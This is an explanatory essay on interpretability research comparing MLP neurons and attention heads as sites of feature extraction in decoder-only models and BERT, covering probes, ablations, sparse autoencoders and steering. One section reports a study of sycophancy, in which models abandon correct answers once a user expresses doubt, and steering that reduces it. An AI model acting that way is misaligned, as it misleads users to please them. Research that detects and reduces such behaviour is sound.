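# MLP neurons in decoder-only language models: are they the main site of feature extraction, and do findings from BERT carry over?

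## Transformer layers, neurons and probes

Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that turn a text into a list of vectors and revise those vectors in a series of layers with the same design. Each layer has two parts. The attention sublayer moves information between words, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) sublayer, also called the feed-forward layer, then processes each word separately. Researchers who want to know what a model has detected in a text, such as that it is in French, have to decide which part to examine. Are MLP neurons the main place where models such as Meta's Llama extract such features? And do findings about BERT, a 2018 Google model that processes text differently, hold for models like Llama?

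### One token through a layer

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. In BERT-base, the smaller of the two models that Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced in *BERT* (2018), this vector has 768 numbers. Every later step adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every sublayer reads from it and adds its result back in. For a token with vector x, one layer does this:

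x′ = x + Attention(x and the vectors of other tokens)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Because the stream is a sum and that matrix is linear, a researcher can split a score into contributions from individual attention heads, neurons and so on. The equations leave out normalization, which rescales the vector. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) notes that early transformers normalized after each sublayer, while modern ones normalize before it. In Llama, the sum itself is therefore not rescaled until after the last layer. BERT follows the original design and rescales the sum after every addition, so its scores split less cleanly.

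An attention sublayer has several attention heads, 12 per layer in BERT-base. For the token at position i, a head computes a weight a_ij for every position j it can attend to, based on how well a projection of vector i matches a projection of vector j. The weights sum to one. The head then adds Σ_j a_ij · W · x_j to the stream at position i, where W is a fixed matrix specific to that head. The weights determine which tokens the information comes from, while W determines which part of their vectors is copied. In "the keys to the cabinet", for example, a head at "cabinet" could copy information from "keys" that the subject is plural, which helps to predict "are" as the next word.

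The MLP sublayer has no access to other positions. If it responds to context, that is because an attention head, in this layer or an earlier one, has already brought the context over. Its plain form is:

MLP(x) = W_out · σ(W_in · x + b)

In BERT-base, W_in turns 768 numbers into 3,072, the nonlinear function σ acts on each of the 3,072 separately, and W_out turns the result back into 768 numbers. The simplest choice for σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. BERT uses GELU, a smoothed version. Now write w_i for row i of W_in and v_i for column i of W_out. The same formula becomes a sum:

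a_i = σ(w_i · x + b_i)

MLP(x) = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + … + a_3072 v_3072

Each term is one neuron. The weights w_i fix the pattern it responds to, a_i is its activation, and v_i is its output vector, the fixed direction it adds to the stream. (Some models also add a constant vector to the sum.) Suppose σ is ReLU and a neuron's input weights match French text. On a French token w · x might be 3, and with a bias of −1 the neuron adds 2v to the stream. On an English token w · x might be 0.5, so the total is negative, ReLU makes it zero, and the neuron adds nothing. Llama and Qwen use a gated variant, in which each activation is the product of two values computed from x, but the output is still a sum of activations times output vectors.

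### Neurons and hidden-state dimensions

BERT-base has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each, or 36,864 in total. Each layer outputs a vector with only 768 coordinates, called hidden-state dimensions. Many studies of BERT also call these coordinates neurons, and *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) still uses the word for coordinates of the residual stream. Ferrando and colleagues use "neuron" only for a value that comes directly out of an elementwise nonlinearity, and the word has only that meaning below.

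A neuron's activation is the result of one computation at one place in the network, whereas a hidden-state dimension is a running total. For example, coordinate 412 after layer 6 of BERT-base combines the token's original entry with contributions from 72 attention heads and 18,432 neurons, all rescaled by layer normalization. Each neuron's output vector has 768 entries, so a single neuron can add to every coordinate.

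There is also a mathematical reason to expect individual neurons to be more meaningful than individual coordinates of the residual stream. If we multiply everything that sublayers write to the stream by a rotation matrix R, and undo R before anything reads from it, the model computes the same function, apart from small effects of normalization, but every coordinate holds a different mixture of information. The architecture therefore gives no reason to prefer the old coordinates over the new ones.

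Inside the MLP, the same kind of rotation changes the function. Suppose two neurons have the values (1, −1) before the nonlinearity. ReLU turns them into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The architecture therefore singles out the neurons as axes, which researchers call a privileged basis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that a privileged basis encourages features to line up with single neurons, though they often don't, and that it is a minimal condition for asking whether one neuron means something.

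This argument is right that the architecture gives the residual stream no privileged basis, but trained models deviate from this a little. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 dimensions, and found that 20 to 60 of those dimensions carried extreme values in a typical layer. The extremes disappeared under a random rotation, so they belonged to particular coordinates. The experiments ruled out normalization as the cause and gave strong evidence against rounding errors. The main remaining candidate was Adam, the training algorithm, because it scales each weight's update separately, which makes its updates depend on the coordinates in which the weights are stored.

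De Varda and colleagues measured how much the choice of coordinates matters for meaning. In 12 models, including versions of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen, they matched each coordinate of one model to the most similar coordinate of another and correlated the pairs on new sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap was positive in every pair of models, but the best rotation the researchers found did far better than either. In a separate test on Pythia, a family of models with public training checkpoints, the gap was close to zero before training and grew during training. This small effect goes slightly against the theory in *Contravariance Theory* (2026), which predicts that separately trained transformers share privileged axes in their MLP and attention branches but not in the coordinates of the residual stream. Studying single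 hidden-state dimensions in BERT can still be informative, but it relies on a weak by-product of training, whereas the architecture itself singles out individual neurons.

### Encoder-only and decoder-only models

BERT is an encoder-only model. Its attention heads can draw on tokens to the left and to the right, and its main training task is to fill in gaps: the training procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random, hides most of them behind a special mask token, and has the model predict the originals. Llama, Qwen and the GPT models are decoder-only. Their heads can draw only on the current token and earlier ones, and the model learns to predict the next token at every position. (The names come from the original transformer, a translation system with an encoder for the source text and a decoder that generated the output.)

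In "she sat on the bank of the river", BERT's vector for "bank" can contain the information that the bank belongs to a river. In Llama, only the vectors from "river" onward can contain it, because a vector can't draw on later words. The last layers also make different predictions. BERT's predict the word at a masked position, while Llama's predict likely next words, such as "of" after "bank".

Devlin and colleagues made BERT-base the same size as OpenAI's first GPT model so that they could compare the two, and they describe the architectures as nearly identical apart from which positions attention can reach. Both types of model use MLP sublayers that process one token at a time. Ferrando and colleagues write that most of what they present about decoder-only models remains relevant to encoder-only ones. This is safe to assume for the equations and most of the methods, but much less safe for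 claims about what particular neurons or heads have learned, because the inputs to those components and the training target both differ.

### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, such as "this text is in French". There is no agreed definition beyond that. Elhage, Hume and colleagues consider three definitions and settle loosely on a somewhat circular one: a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses a stricter definition: a structure in the activations that both predicts a concept and has a causal effect on how the model behaves with respect to it. A neuron that is active on French text would meet this definition only if it also affected how the model handles French.

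Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. For example, a neuron might be active on both French text and chemical formulas. A popular explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than there are dimensions by using overlapping directions. An n-dimensional space can hold only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n.

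Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed the effect in a tiny network with five input features and only two dimensions to represent them. When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. The features in the pentagon interfere with each other because their directions are not perpendicular. If the five directions have equal length and one feature is present at strength 1, its two neighbors appear to be present at 0.31 and the other two at −0.81. ReLU removes the negative values, and a bias can remove the small positive ones. Errors mostly arise when several features occur together, which is rare if each feature is rare.

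The literature often makes superposition in large language models sound more certain than it is. Barez and colleagues call it a hypothesis and point out that polysemantic neurons don't establish it, because Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that such neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own.

If features do lie along overlapping directions, researchers need another way to find them, and the usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second network that learns to rewrite an activation vector h as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. It computes a long list of nonnegative strengths z, most of them zero, and rebuilds the vector as ĥ = D · z, where the columns of D are the dictionary's directions. Training minimizes

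‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Σ z_i

so the first term rewards accurate rebuilding and the second keeps the number of active entries low. One entry might be active only on French text even though no single neuron is. An SAE can work on the residual stream as well as on an MLP, since it doesn't need a privileged basis. But its success is weak evidence for superposition, because, as Barez and colleagues note, the method can find readable features where there is none.

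### What probes and ablations show

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from a model's internal activations. Part of speech is a standard example in Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021). A researcher runs the model on labeled sentences, stores the activation vector for each word, trains the classifier on some of these vectors to tell nouns from verbs, and tests it on the rest. Training the probe does not change the model. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses sparse probes, which draw on at most k neurons. With k = 1, a probe can test whether a single neuron is enough to tell French text from other text.

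A probe can learn a task by itself, so a high score must be compared with a baseline. Belinkov describes a control by Hewitt and Liang, who replaced the true labels with random ones, so that a probe could succeed only by memorizing. They subtracted the score on random labels from the score on real labels and called the difference selectivity. A probe that scored 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones would provide little evidence about the model. Linear probes tend to have high selectivity, while more complex probes tend to have low selectivity.

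Even a selective probe shows only that the information can be decoded from the activations, not that the model uses it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy tested this by training models on data in which a property had the same value in every example, so it was useless for the task. Probes could still recover the property from the models' activations.

An MLP neuron's activation depends only on the vector that the sublayer reads, so any information in the neurons was already in the residual stream in some form. If a probe can detect French text from a layer's neurons, that MLP may have computed the feature, or an earlier layer may have. To attribute the feature to the MLP, a researcher has to show that it is harder to decode from the sublayer's input than from its neurons, or run an intervention.

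The usual intervention is ablation, which means switching off a component and seeing what changes. If a neuron seems to represent French, researchers can set its activation to zero and check whether the model gets worse at predicting French text. But if the activation is normally around 0.5, setting it to zero puts the model in a state that never occurs in ordinary use, which may itself make the predictions worse. Many researchers therefore substitute the neuron's mean activation, or its activation on some other text.

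Barez and colleagues measure an ablation's effect as the share of performance it removes, so a fall in accuracy from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.25. They recommend ablating the same number of random components for comparison, and checking whether unrelated abilities also suffer. A large, specific drop is good evidence that the model relies on the neuron for that task, but not that the neuron is sufficient for it. The absence of a drop is harder to interpret because later layers sometimes compensate for a missing component, which Ferrando and colleagues call self-repair. A neuron can therefore matter in normal operation even if removing it barely affects performance.

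## Why the MLP is thought to do most of the feature extraction

Gurnee and colleagues chose to probe MLP neurons because, they argue, attention moves information between positions, while MLP layers apply a nonlinear function to each token separately "and therefore perform the majority of the feature extraction". They also mention that the MLP layers hold about two thirds of a model's parameters, and that neurons, unlike coordinates of the residual stream, form a privileged basis.

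The "therefore" depends on the assumptions that extracting a feature takes a nonlinear step and that attention doesn't provide one because it only moves information. The parameter count and the privileged basis are other reasons to look at the MLP. Gurnee and colleagues present all of this as background. They probed only MLP neurons, so their experiments don't show whether probing attention outputs would have worked as well.

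### A neuron for "social security"

"Social security" is two tokens, and together they mean something that neither means alone. At the position of "security", the token's initial vector contains no information about the word before it. An attention head that always attends one position back can copy "social" over. Let s be 1 if the previous token is "social" and 0 otherwise, and let c be 1 if the current token is "security". A neuron with weights 1 and 1 and a bias of −1.5 then has the activation

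a = ReLU(s + c − 1.5)

When both words are present, the sum is 0.5 and the neuron fires. The sum is −0.5 with only one word and −1.5 with neither, and ReLU turns both negative values into zero. When the neuron fires, it adds 0.5 times its output vector to the stream, and later layers can use that direction as a signal for "social security". Gurnee and colleagues think that merging tokens into larger units like this is one of the main functions of early layers.

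A linear function can't do the same job. Any function f that is linear up to a constant satisfies

f(1,1) = f(1,0) + f(0,1) − f(0,0)

so if it gives zero for "social" alone, for "security" alone and for neither, it also gives zero for the pair. The argument is right that a feature of this kind needs a nonlinear step somewhere.

A linear probe can mislocate that step because it applies a threshold of its own. If we train one on s and c before the MLP has done anything, it can learn the rule s + c > 1.5 and detect "social security" perfectly, although the model hasn't computed the feature yet. This wouldn't happen with a feature such as "exactly one of the two words is present", because no single threshold on a weighted sum of s and c picks out those cases. Two neurons, ReLU(s − c) and ReLU(c − s), do pick them out, so a linear probe would fail on the input to this MLP and succeed on its neurons.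 Many features of interest are probably closer to the "social security" case, where a linear probe can succeed before the model has computed the feature.

### Attention does more than move information

In the example, attention only copies a word. But attention has a nonlinearity too. A head computes a score for every position it can attend to, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

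a_ij = exp(score_ij) / Σ_k exp(score_ik)

The attention score depends on both the current token and the earlier one, so a head can detect a pair of words without an MLP. Suppose a head can attend only to the previous token and a start-of-text token. The start-of-text token always scores 5, and the head copies nothing from it. The previous token scores 10 if the pair is "social security" and 0 otherwise. Its attention weight is then e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + e⁵), or about 0.993, for "social security" and 1/(1 + e⁵), or about 0.007, for any other pair. The head therefore writes a strong signal to the residual stream only when both words are present.

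The two nonlinearities are closely related. *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* (2023) shows how to turn an MLP neuron into an attention head with one internal dimension. The head attends only to the current token, with score x, and to a fixed bias token, with score 0. Softmax gives the current token a weight of 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If the head copies the value x from the current token and 0 from the bias token, its output is x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which is SiLU, the nonlinear function in Llama's MLP.

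Replacing an MLP with such heads would take one per neuron, but a layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons and only 32 heads. This suggests a better argument for the MLP than the claim that attention only moves information. A head can respond to many word pairs, but the direction it writes depends only on the earlier token. If one head responded to both "social security" and "social science", it would copy the same vector from "social" both times, whereas two neurons can give the phrases separate directions.

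In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) tested the division of labor by training small Llama-style models with some weights frozen at their random starting values. In a chain task, the model had to find the last occurrence of the current token, take the token that followed it, and repeat. In a retrieval task, it had to find the value that belonged to a key earlier in the text. In a memorization task, it had to store 262,144 random key-value pairs in its weights.

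| Version of the model | Chain | Retrieval | Memorization | Bits stored per trainable weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything trained | 99.99% | 100% | 100% | 2.98 |
| MLP frozen | 99.89% | 100% | 19% | 1.13 |
| Attention queries and keys frozen | 96.73% | 97.01% | 69% | 2.25 |
| Fixed random mixing instead of attention | 48.58% | 11.24% | 67% | 2.18 |

Finding a pattern in the text required attention weights that depend on the input, but it worked almost perfectly with random MLP weights. Memorization suffered most from freezing the MLP. That version had half as many trainable weights, but it also stored less per weight, so the smaller number can't fully explain the drop. The results support some division of labor, but not quite the one in the argument, because "the token that followed the last occurrence of this one" is itself a property of the input, and finding it depended mostly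 on attention. However, a frozen MLP still applies its nonlinear function, so the experiment doesn't show that attention could find the pattern alone.

*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports an earlier experiment with a similar result for memorization. The researchers continued training a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and inserted a passage once every 10,000 examples. When they froze the attention heads as they were after ordinary training, the model still memorized 40 tokens on average, about 80% as many as when all weights were trainable. When the passage appeared only once every 50,000 examples, training either the MLP or attention alone was not enough. Both experiments test the storage of arbitrary sequences or pairs, which is different from detecting a feature such as a text being in French.

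### What the parameter share measures

In BERT-base, for example, the MLP holds two thirds of each layer's weights, excluding biases and normalization. Attention uses four 768 × 768 matrices, for queries, keys, values and the output, which total 2.36 million weights. The MLP uses two 768 × 3,072 matrices, which hold 4.72 million of the layer's 7.08 million weights.

Llama's gated MLP has three matrices. In the notation of Dong and colleagues, it computes

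MLP(x) = W_D (φ(W_G x) ⊙ W_U x)

where φ is the nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry. In Llama-3.1-8B each matrix has 4,096 × 14,336 weights, for a total of 176.2 million per layer. The query and output matrices of attention have 4,096 × 4,096 weights each, but the key and value matrices have only 4,096 × 1,024, because groups of four heads share their keys and values. Attention therefore has 41.9 million weights, and the MLP's share is 176.2/218.1, or about 81%.

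The MLP's larger share of parameters in Llama doesn't show that Llama extracts more of its features there than BERT does, because engineers choose these proportions for cost and performance, before training has produced any features. Much of the increase comes from Llama's smaller key and value matrices, which save memory when the model generates text. With full-size matrices, the MLP's share would be 72%.

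A weight count also doesn't distinguish detection from storage. Each neuron in Llama-3.1-8B has 12,288 weights, whether it detects an important feature, helps to store a rarely used fact or does almost nothing. The memorization results suggest that MLP weights are especially useful for storage. The MLP's share of the parameters is a good reason not to ignore it, because any full account of the model has to explain what most of its weights do. But that share can't show where the model computes a particular feature.

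### Computing, reading and alignment

The claim that most features are "in the MLP" can mean that the MLP computes them, that a probe can read them most easily from its neurons, or that single neurons match them better than single units elsewhere do. Researchers often treat these claims as the same, but each could be true without the others.

Suppose a neuron in layer 2 computes a feature for the phrase "social security". Its output vector stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it, so a probe may be able to read the feature from the stream after layer 2, from the neurons of layer 10, or from the output of a head that copies it to another position. Gurnee and colleagues make a related distinction between two forms of superposition. In the residual stream, the model stores features it has already computed, and the difficulty is fitting many of them into few dimensions. In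 the MLP neurons, the model computes new features, and the nonlinear function makes the interference between features harder to understand. They add that attention may also compute features in superposition across several heads.

The privileged basis is relevant only to whether features align with single neurons. Each attention head in BERT-base reduces each token's vector to a value vector of 64 numbers, takes a weighted sum of these value vectors, and uses a second matrix to expand the sum to 768 numbers. The rotation argument for the residual stream also applies to the 64 numbers, so they have no privileged basis. The heads are distinct units, because each has its own attention weights, but they are much coarser than neurons. The lack of a privileged basis within a head is a good reason to expect single neurons to be easier to interpret than single coordinates of an attention output. Gurnee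 and colleagues also found that single neurons detected compound words better than random combinations of neurons did. That comparison used only MLP neurons, so it supports the choice of neurons as axes but doesn't show whether the MLP or attention computed the features.

### Features in attention outputs

Attention outputs almost certainly contain many interpretable features, whereas one might expect them to contain little beyond copies of what earlier MLPs had computed if the MLP did nearly all of the feature extraction. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) joined the outputs of all heads in a layer into one vector, just before the final linear map, and trained a sparse autoencoder on it. For each layer, they then inspected 30 randomly chosen features that were active at least some of the time. In GPT-2 Small, they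 judged 80% of these features interpretable on average, ranging from 60% in layer 8 to 97% in layers 0, 2 and 4. In the one layer of Gemma-2B that they tested, the figure was 66%. These percentages are based on human judgments of small samples.

Some of the features describe the wider context, such as a text being about pets, and earlier MLPs may have computed them. This can't explain the features in layer 0, where attention receives only token embeddings and positions, although early heads mostly produce simple features such as single tokens and word pairs. It also doesn't explain what the researchers call induction features very well. One of these is active on a token that was followed by "board" earlier in the text, such as the second "black" in a passage that has already mentioned a blackboard, and it helps the model predict "board" again. The feature depends on a match between two positions,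 which is what attention weights compute. Kissane and colleagues knew of no induction feature from an SAE trained on an MLP and hypothesized that such features are unique to attention.

However, single attention heads are not a clean substitute for neurons. Kissane and colleagues looked at the ten features most closely associated with each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads and estimated that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles.

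There is also a geometric difference between the two sublayers. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured how many directions each site uses. They collected 10 million activation vectors per site and computed the singular values σ_k, which describe how much the vectors vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The effective rank is

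exp(−Σ p_k log p_k), where p_k = σ_k / Σ σ_j

Effective rank equals the full number of dimensions if the variation is spread evenly, and 1 if it all lies along one line. Attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of the available dimensions, while MLP outputs and the residual stream were around 90%. The pattern held across GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3. In a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 39% of the dimensions of the attention output were enough to recover over 99% of its contribution to prediction, compared with 95% for the MLP output.

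This may mean that the MLP writes a greater variety of features, but effective rank does not count features if they are in superposition. The sublayers' effect on the stream also differs from what their outputs alone suggest. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) measured the stream before and after each sublayer at a bottleneck layer of Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Attention raised the stream's effective rank by 5.4% on average, and the MLP lowered it by 6.6%.

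Because attention outputs have low rank, many SAE dictionary entries start out pointing in directions that the activations hardly use, and they never become active. In an SAE with a million entries for attention outputs of Llama-3.1-8B, 87% were dead. Wang and colleagues brought this below 1% by starting the entries inside the subspace that the activations occupy and changing the optimizer. Anyone who compares how many features SAEs find in attention and in the MLP therefore has to check that the difference doesn't come from training.

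### The same probe at several sites

Studies from 2025 and 2026 that probed different sites in the same decoder-only model found no consistent advantage for the MLP. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained linear probes to tell which of five relations connects two entities in a sentence, using five labeled examples of each relation. They recorded activations just before the model produced the second entity and kept the 3,000 most informative values per relation. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes reached 86.8% on attention activations and 85.9% on MLP activations. In Qwen3-4B, they reached 75.1% on attention and 80.4% on the MLP. In two smaller Llama models, the results for the two sites differed by about two points or less.

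The probe was most accurate with a third option, the separate contribution of every attention head, reaching 91.1% in Llama-3.1-8B and 89.7% in Qwen3-4B. Passing these contributions through the MLP lowered accuracy slightly, to 90.0% and 88.4%. Separating the heads gives the probe many more values to select from, which may explain part of the gain. Still, if the MLP made relations much easier to read, passing the contributions through it should have raised accuracy.

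Probes on the residual stream raise a different problem, because the stream contains the output of both sublayers. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) probed for a form of sycophancy in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user expresses doubt. In Gemma-3-4B, the best probe on the stream reached 99.6% and the best probe on the MLP 97.3%. The stream's small lead is almost no evidence about which sublayer computed the signal.

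Some tasks are also too easy to show which site extracts a feature. Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, gave Gemma-2-9B-it a game in which one choice came with either pain or pleasure. Linear classifiers separated the two conditions perfectly at attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream within the first two layers. One would expect perfect scores at every site, because the prompts contained the word "pain" or "pleasure" and the researchers fitted and scored the classifiers on the same prompts.

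The results also depend on which property is probed. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed for the dictionary form of a word, such as "walk" for "walked", in BERT and several newer decoder-only models. In the middle layers, accuracy was roughly 20–40% on attention outputs and 60–90% on the residual stream. The gap was much smaller for grammatical endings. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025), however, probes for harmful content in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did slightly better on attention outputs than on the residual stream, with 90% against 89% on test data and 65% against 60% on data of a different kind. This is probably because a word's identity is in its own vector from the start, so attention doesn't have to copy it there, while judging whether a request is harmful requires combining information from many words. Neither comparison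 included the MLP.

### Interventions at several sites

Genadi and colleagues then tested whether the signals they had found could change the model's behavior. While the model was answering, they shifted its activations along the direction each probe had learned, a method called steering. The table gives the share of initially correct answers that the model abandoned.

| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
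|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| MLP | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Random direction, attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Random direction, MLP | 42.6% | 44.7% |

Steering the MLP worked no better than adding a random direction there, even though the MLP probe was 97.3% accurate in Gemma, so high probe accuracy is a poor guide to where an intervention will work. The comparison may favor attention somewhat, since the researchers searched over both the number of heads and the strength of the intervention. It also concerns a behavior that depends on the user's earlier words, and the heads with the strongest signal attended mainly to the later part of the dialogue, including the user's disagreement. Bianco and Shiller likewise got their largest steering effect from an attention output, in layer 14, but they examined only the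 first 16 of the model's 42 layers.

Other interventions show that both sublayers contribute. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025), the researchers copied activations from a text expressing one emotion into the model's processing of another text, to see if the model would then name the first text's emotion. This worked best in the middle layers for both attention outputs and MLP outputs, across several model families.

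Arithmetic provides some evidence for the MLP, though the comparison with attention is uneven. *All for One* (2025) tested Llama-3-8B on sums such as A + B + C and applied the model's final matrix to intermediate vectors to see which answer they already favored. The correct answer became readable after the MLP at around layer 24, whereas only two attention heads, in layers 26 and 28, consistently predicted it. The MLPs may well have computed the sum, but the measurement after each MLP used the whole residual stream, including everything attention had added up to that point, while the measurement for each head used only that head's output.

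Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest recent evidence for the MLP in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*. They looked for components that respond to how story-like a text is, and selected attention heads, MLP neurons and residual-stream SAE features whose activity had a correlation of at least 0.5 with ratings of the text. They ablated each group and checked whether the model's predictions got worse mainly on story-like passages. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between a passage's rating and how much worse the predictions got was 0.27 for 28 heads, 0.65 for 4,157 neurons and 0.84 for 1,211 SAE features. In Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 0.13, 0.65 and 0.86, and in GPT-2 Small they were −0.01, 0.84 and 0.83. Random groups of the same size had correlations close to zero.

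Neurons outperformed heads by a wide margin in all three models, which supports the view that neurons are better units for isolating a feature. This is weaker evidence that the MLP computes the feature, because the selection method put heads at a disadvantage. Liu and colleagues measured a head's activity by the length of its output vector, ignoring its direction. A head whose output vectors were equally long for stories and instruction manuals, but pointed in a different direction for each, could not have been selected.

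## Attention heads in BERT

Much early research on BERT was on its attention heads, because their weights are easy to read. For a text of n tokens, a head's weights a_ij form an n × n map, which a researcher can plot without training anything. A neuron's activation is harder to interpret, since a value of 2.3 at "river" means little until we compare it with the neuron's values on many other texts.

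### Heads that match grammatical relations

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) examined all 144 attention heads of BERT-base. Some heads attend mainly by position: four put more than half of their attention on the previous token, and five put more than half on the next one. To test for grammatical relations, the researchers treated each head as a classifier that needs no training. For each word, they took the other word that received the most attention as the head's prediction. They compared these predictions with annotated sentences from the Wall Street Journal, and with a baseline that always picks the word at a fixed distance, such as one to the right. The table shows the best head for eight of the relations, where 8-10 means head 10 in layer 8.

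| Attention runs from … to … | Head | Accuracy | Baseline | Usual direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle to verb ("up" to "gave") | 6-7 | 99.1% | 91.4% | Backward |
| Determiner to noun ("the" to "cat") | 8-11 | 94.3% | 51.7% | Forward |
| Direct object to verb | 8-10 | 86.8% | 40.0% | Backward |
| Passive auxiliary to main verb ("was" to "eaten") | 4-10 | 82.5% | 40.5% | Forward |
| Possessive to noun ("her" to "car") | 7-6 | 80.5% | 47.7% | Forward |
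| Preposition to its object | 9-6 | 76.3% | 34.6% | Forward |
| Noun to the noun it modifies | 4-10 | 70.4% | 70.2% | Forward |
| Subject to verb | 8-2 | 58.5% | 45.5% | Forward |

A head's margin over the baseline matters more than its accuracy. Head 6-7 is almost perfect on particles, but choosing the previous word is nearly as accurate. The results for direct objects and determiners are much more impressive because the heads beat the baseline by more than 40 points. Picking the best of 144 heads for each relation inflates their scores a little, but it can't plausibly explain gaps that large.

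No single head captures grammar as a whole. The best one identifies the word that another word grammatically depends on 34.5% of the time, against 26.3% for the baseline. In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and Bordia (2019) likewise found heads that specialize in some grammatical relations in BERT and its variant RoBERTa, but no head that parsed whole sentences significantly better than a trivial baseline.

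Head 5-4 also links mentions of the same person or thing. Given a mention, it picks out an earlier one 65% of the time, compared with 52% for a baseline that matches main words and 69% for a simple rule-based system.

To see how much grammar the heads contain together, Clark and colleagues trained a probe on the attention weights of all 144. It scores word i as the word on which j depends by

p(i | j) ∝ exp(Σ_k (w_k a_ij^k + u_k a_ji^k))

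where k runs over the heads and w_k and u_k are learned. This probe found the right word 61% of the time, and 77% when w_k and u_k could vary with the two words involved. The second version reached only 30% on a BERT whose weights were random apart from the embeddings. A probe on BERT's hidden vectors had scored 80% on an easier measure that ignores the direction of each relation. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the attention maps contain much of the grammar that probes can find in the vectors. It doesn't show that attention computed this grammar alone, since the weights in layer 8 depend on vectors that seven earlier MLPs have already changed.

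### Attention to the separator token

Each BERT training input consists of two passages, each followed by a separator token (SEP). In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention goes to these two tokens, although an even spread over 128 tokens would give them 1/64.

Clark and colleagues suggest that attention to the separator token, SEP, is a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so the attention has to go somewhere even when the head's pattern is absent. In head 8-10, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that aren't nouns mostly attend to SEP. If SEP instead collected information about the passage for other heads to use, heads should attend broadly when they process SEP itself, but more than 90% of their attention there goes to the two separators.

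The researchers tested this by computing how much a small change in each attention weight changes BERT's training loss. From layer 5 onward, where attention to SEP becomes high, changing the weights on SEP has very little effect on the loss. In *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026) confirmed the no-op account in BERT models that rank search results. They add that the special token at the start of the input may have a similar role until the middle layers.

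An attention map shows only the weights a_ij, but a head adds a_ij · W · x_j to the stream for each token j, so a large weight does not always mean a large contribution. For example, a weight of 0.9 on a token whose W · x_j has length 0.1 contributes less than a weight of 0.1 on one with length 5.

### Removing heads

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, found that BERT can do without many of its heads. They fine-tuned BERT-base to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and then replaced the output of selected heads with zeros. Removing a single head usually made little difference to accuracy, and they could reduce any one layer to its best head without a statistically significant loss.

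To prune heads across the whole model, they multiplied each head's output by a switch ξ_h, which is 1 when the head is on and 0 when it is off, and ranked the heads by

I_h = average of |∂L/∂ξ_h|

where L is the loss. Starting with the lowest scores, they could remove about 40% of the heads without a noticeable effect. Beyond that, accuracy dropped sharply.

The pruning result is compatible with the grammatical findings, because the task may not require a model to know which noun is the object of which verb, and the remaining heads may compensate for a missing one. Clark and colleagues also cite work by Voita and colleagues on translation models, in which the important heads that survived pruning tended to be the ones with recognizable roles. But the pruning result means that a head's close match with a grammatical relation is not evidence that the head matters for a given task.

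### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, questioned whether attention weights can explain a prediction. They mostly tested recurrent networks with a single attention layer on top, not transformers. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied with experiments on the same kind of network.

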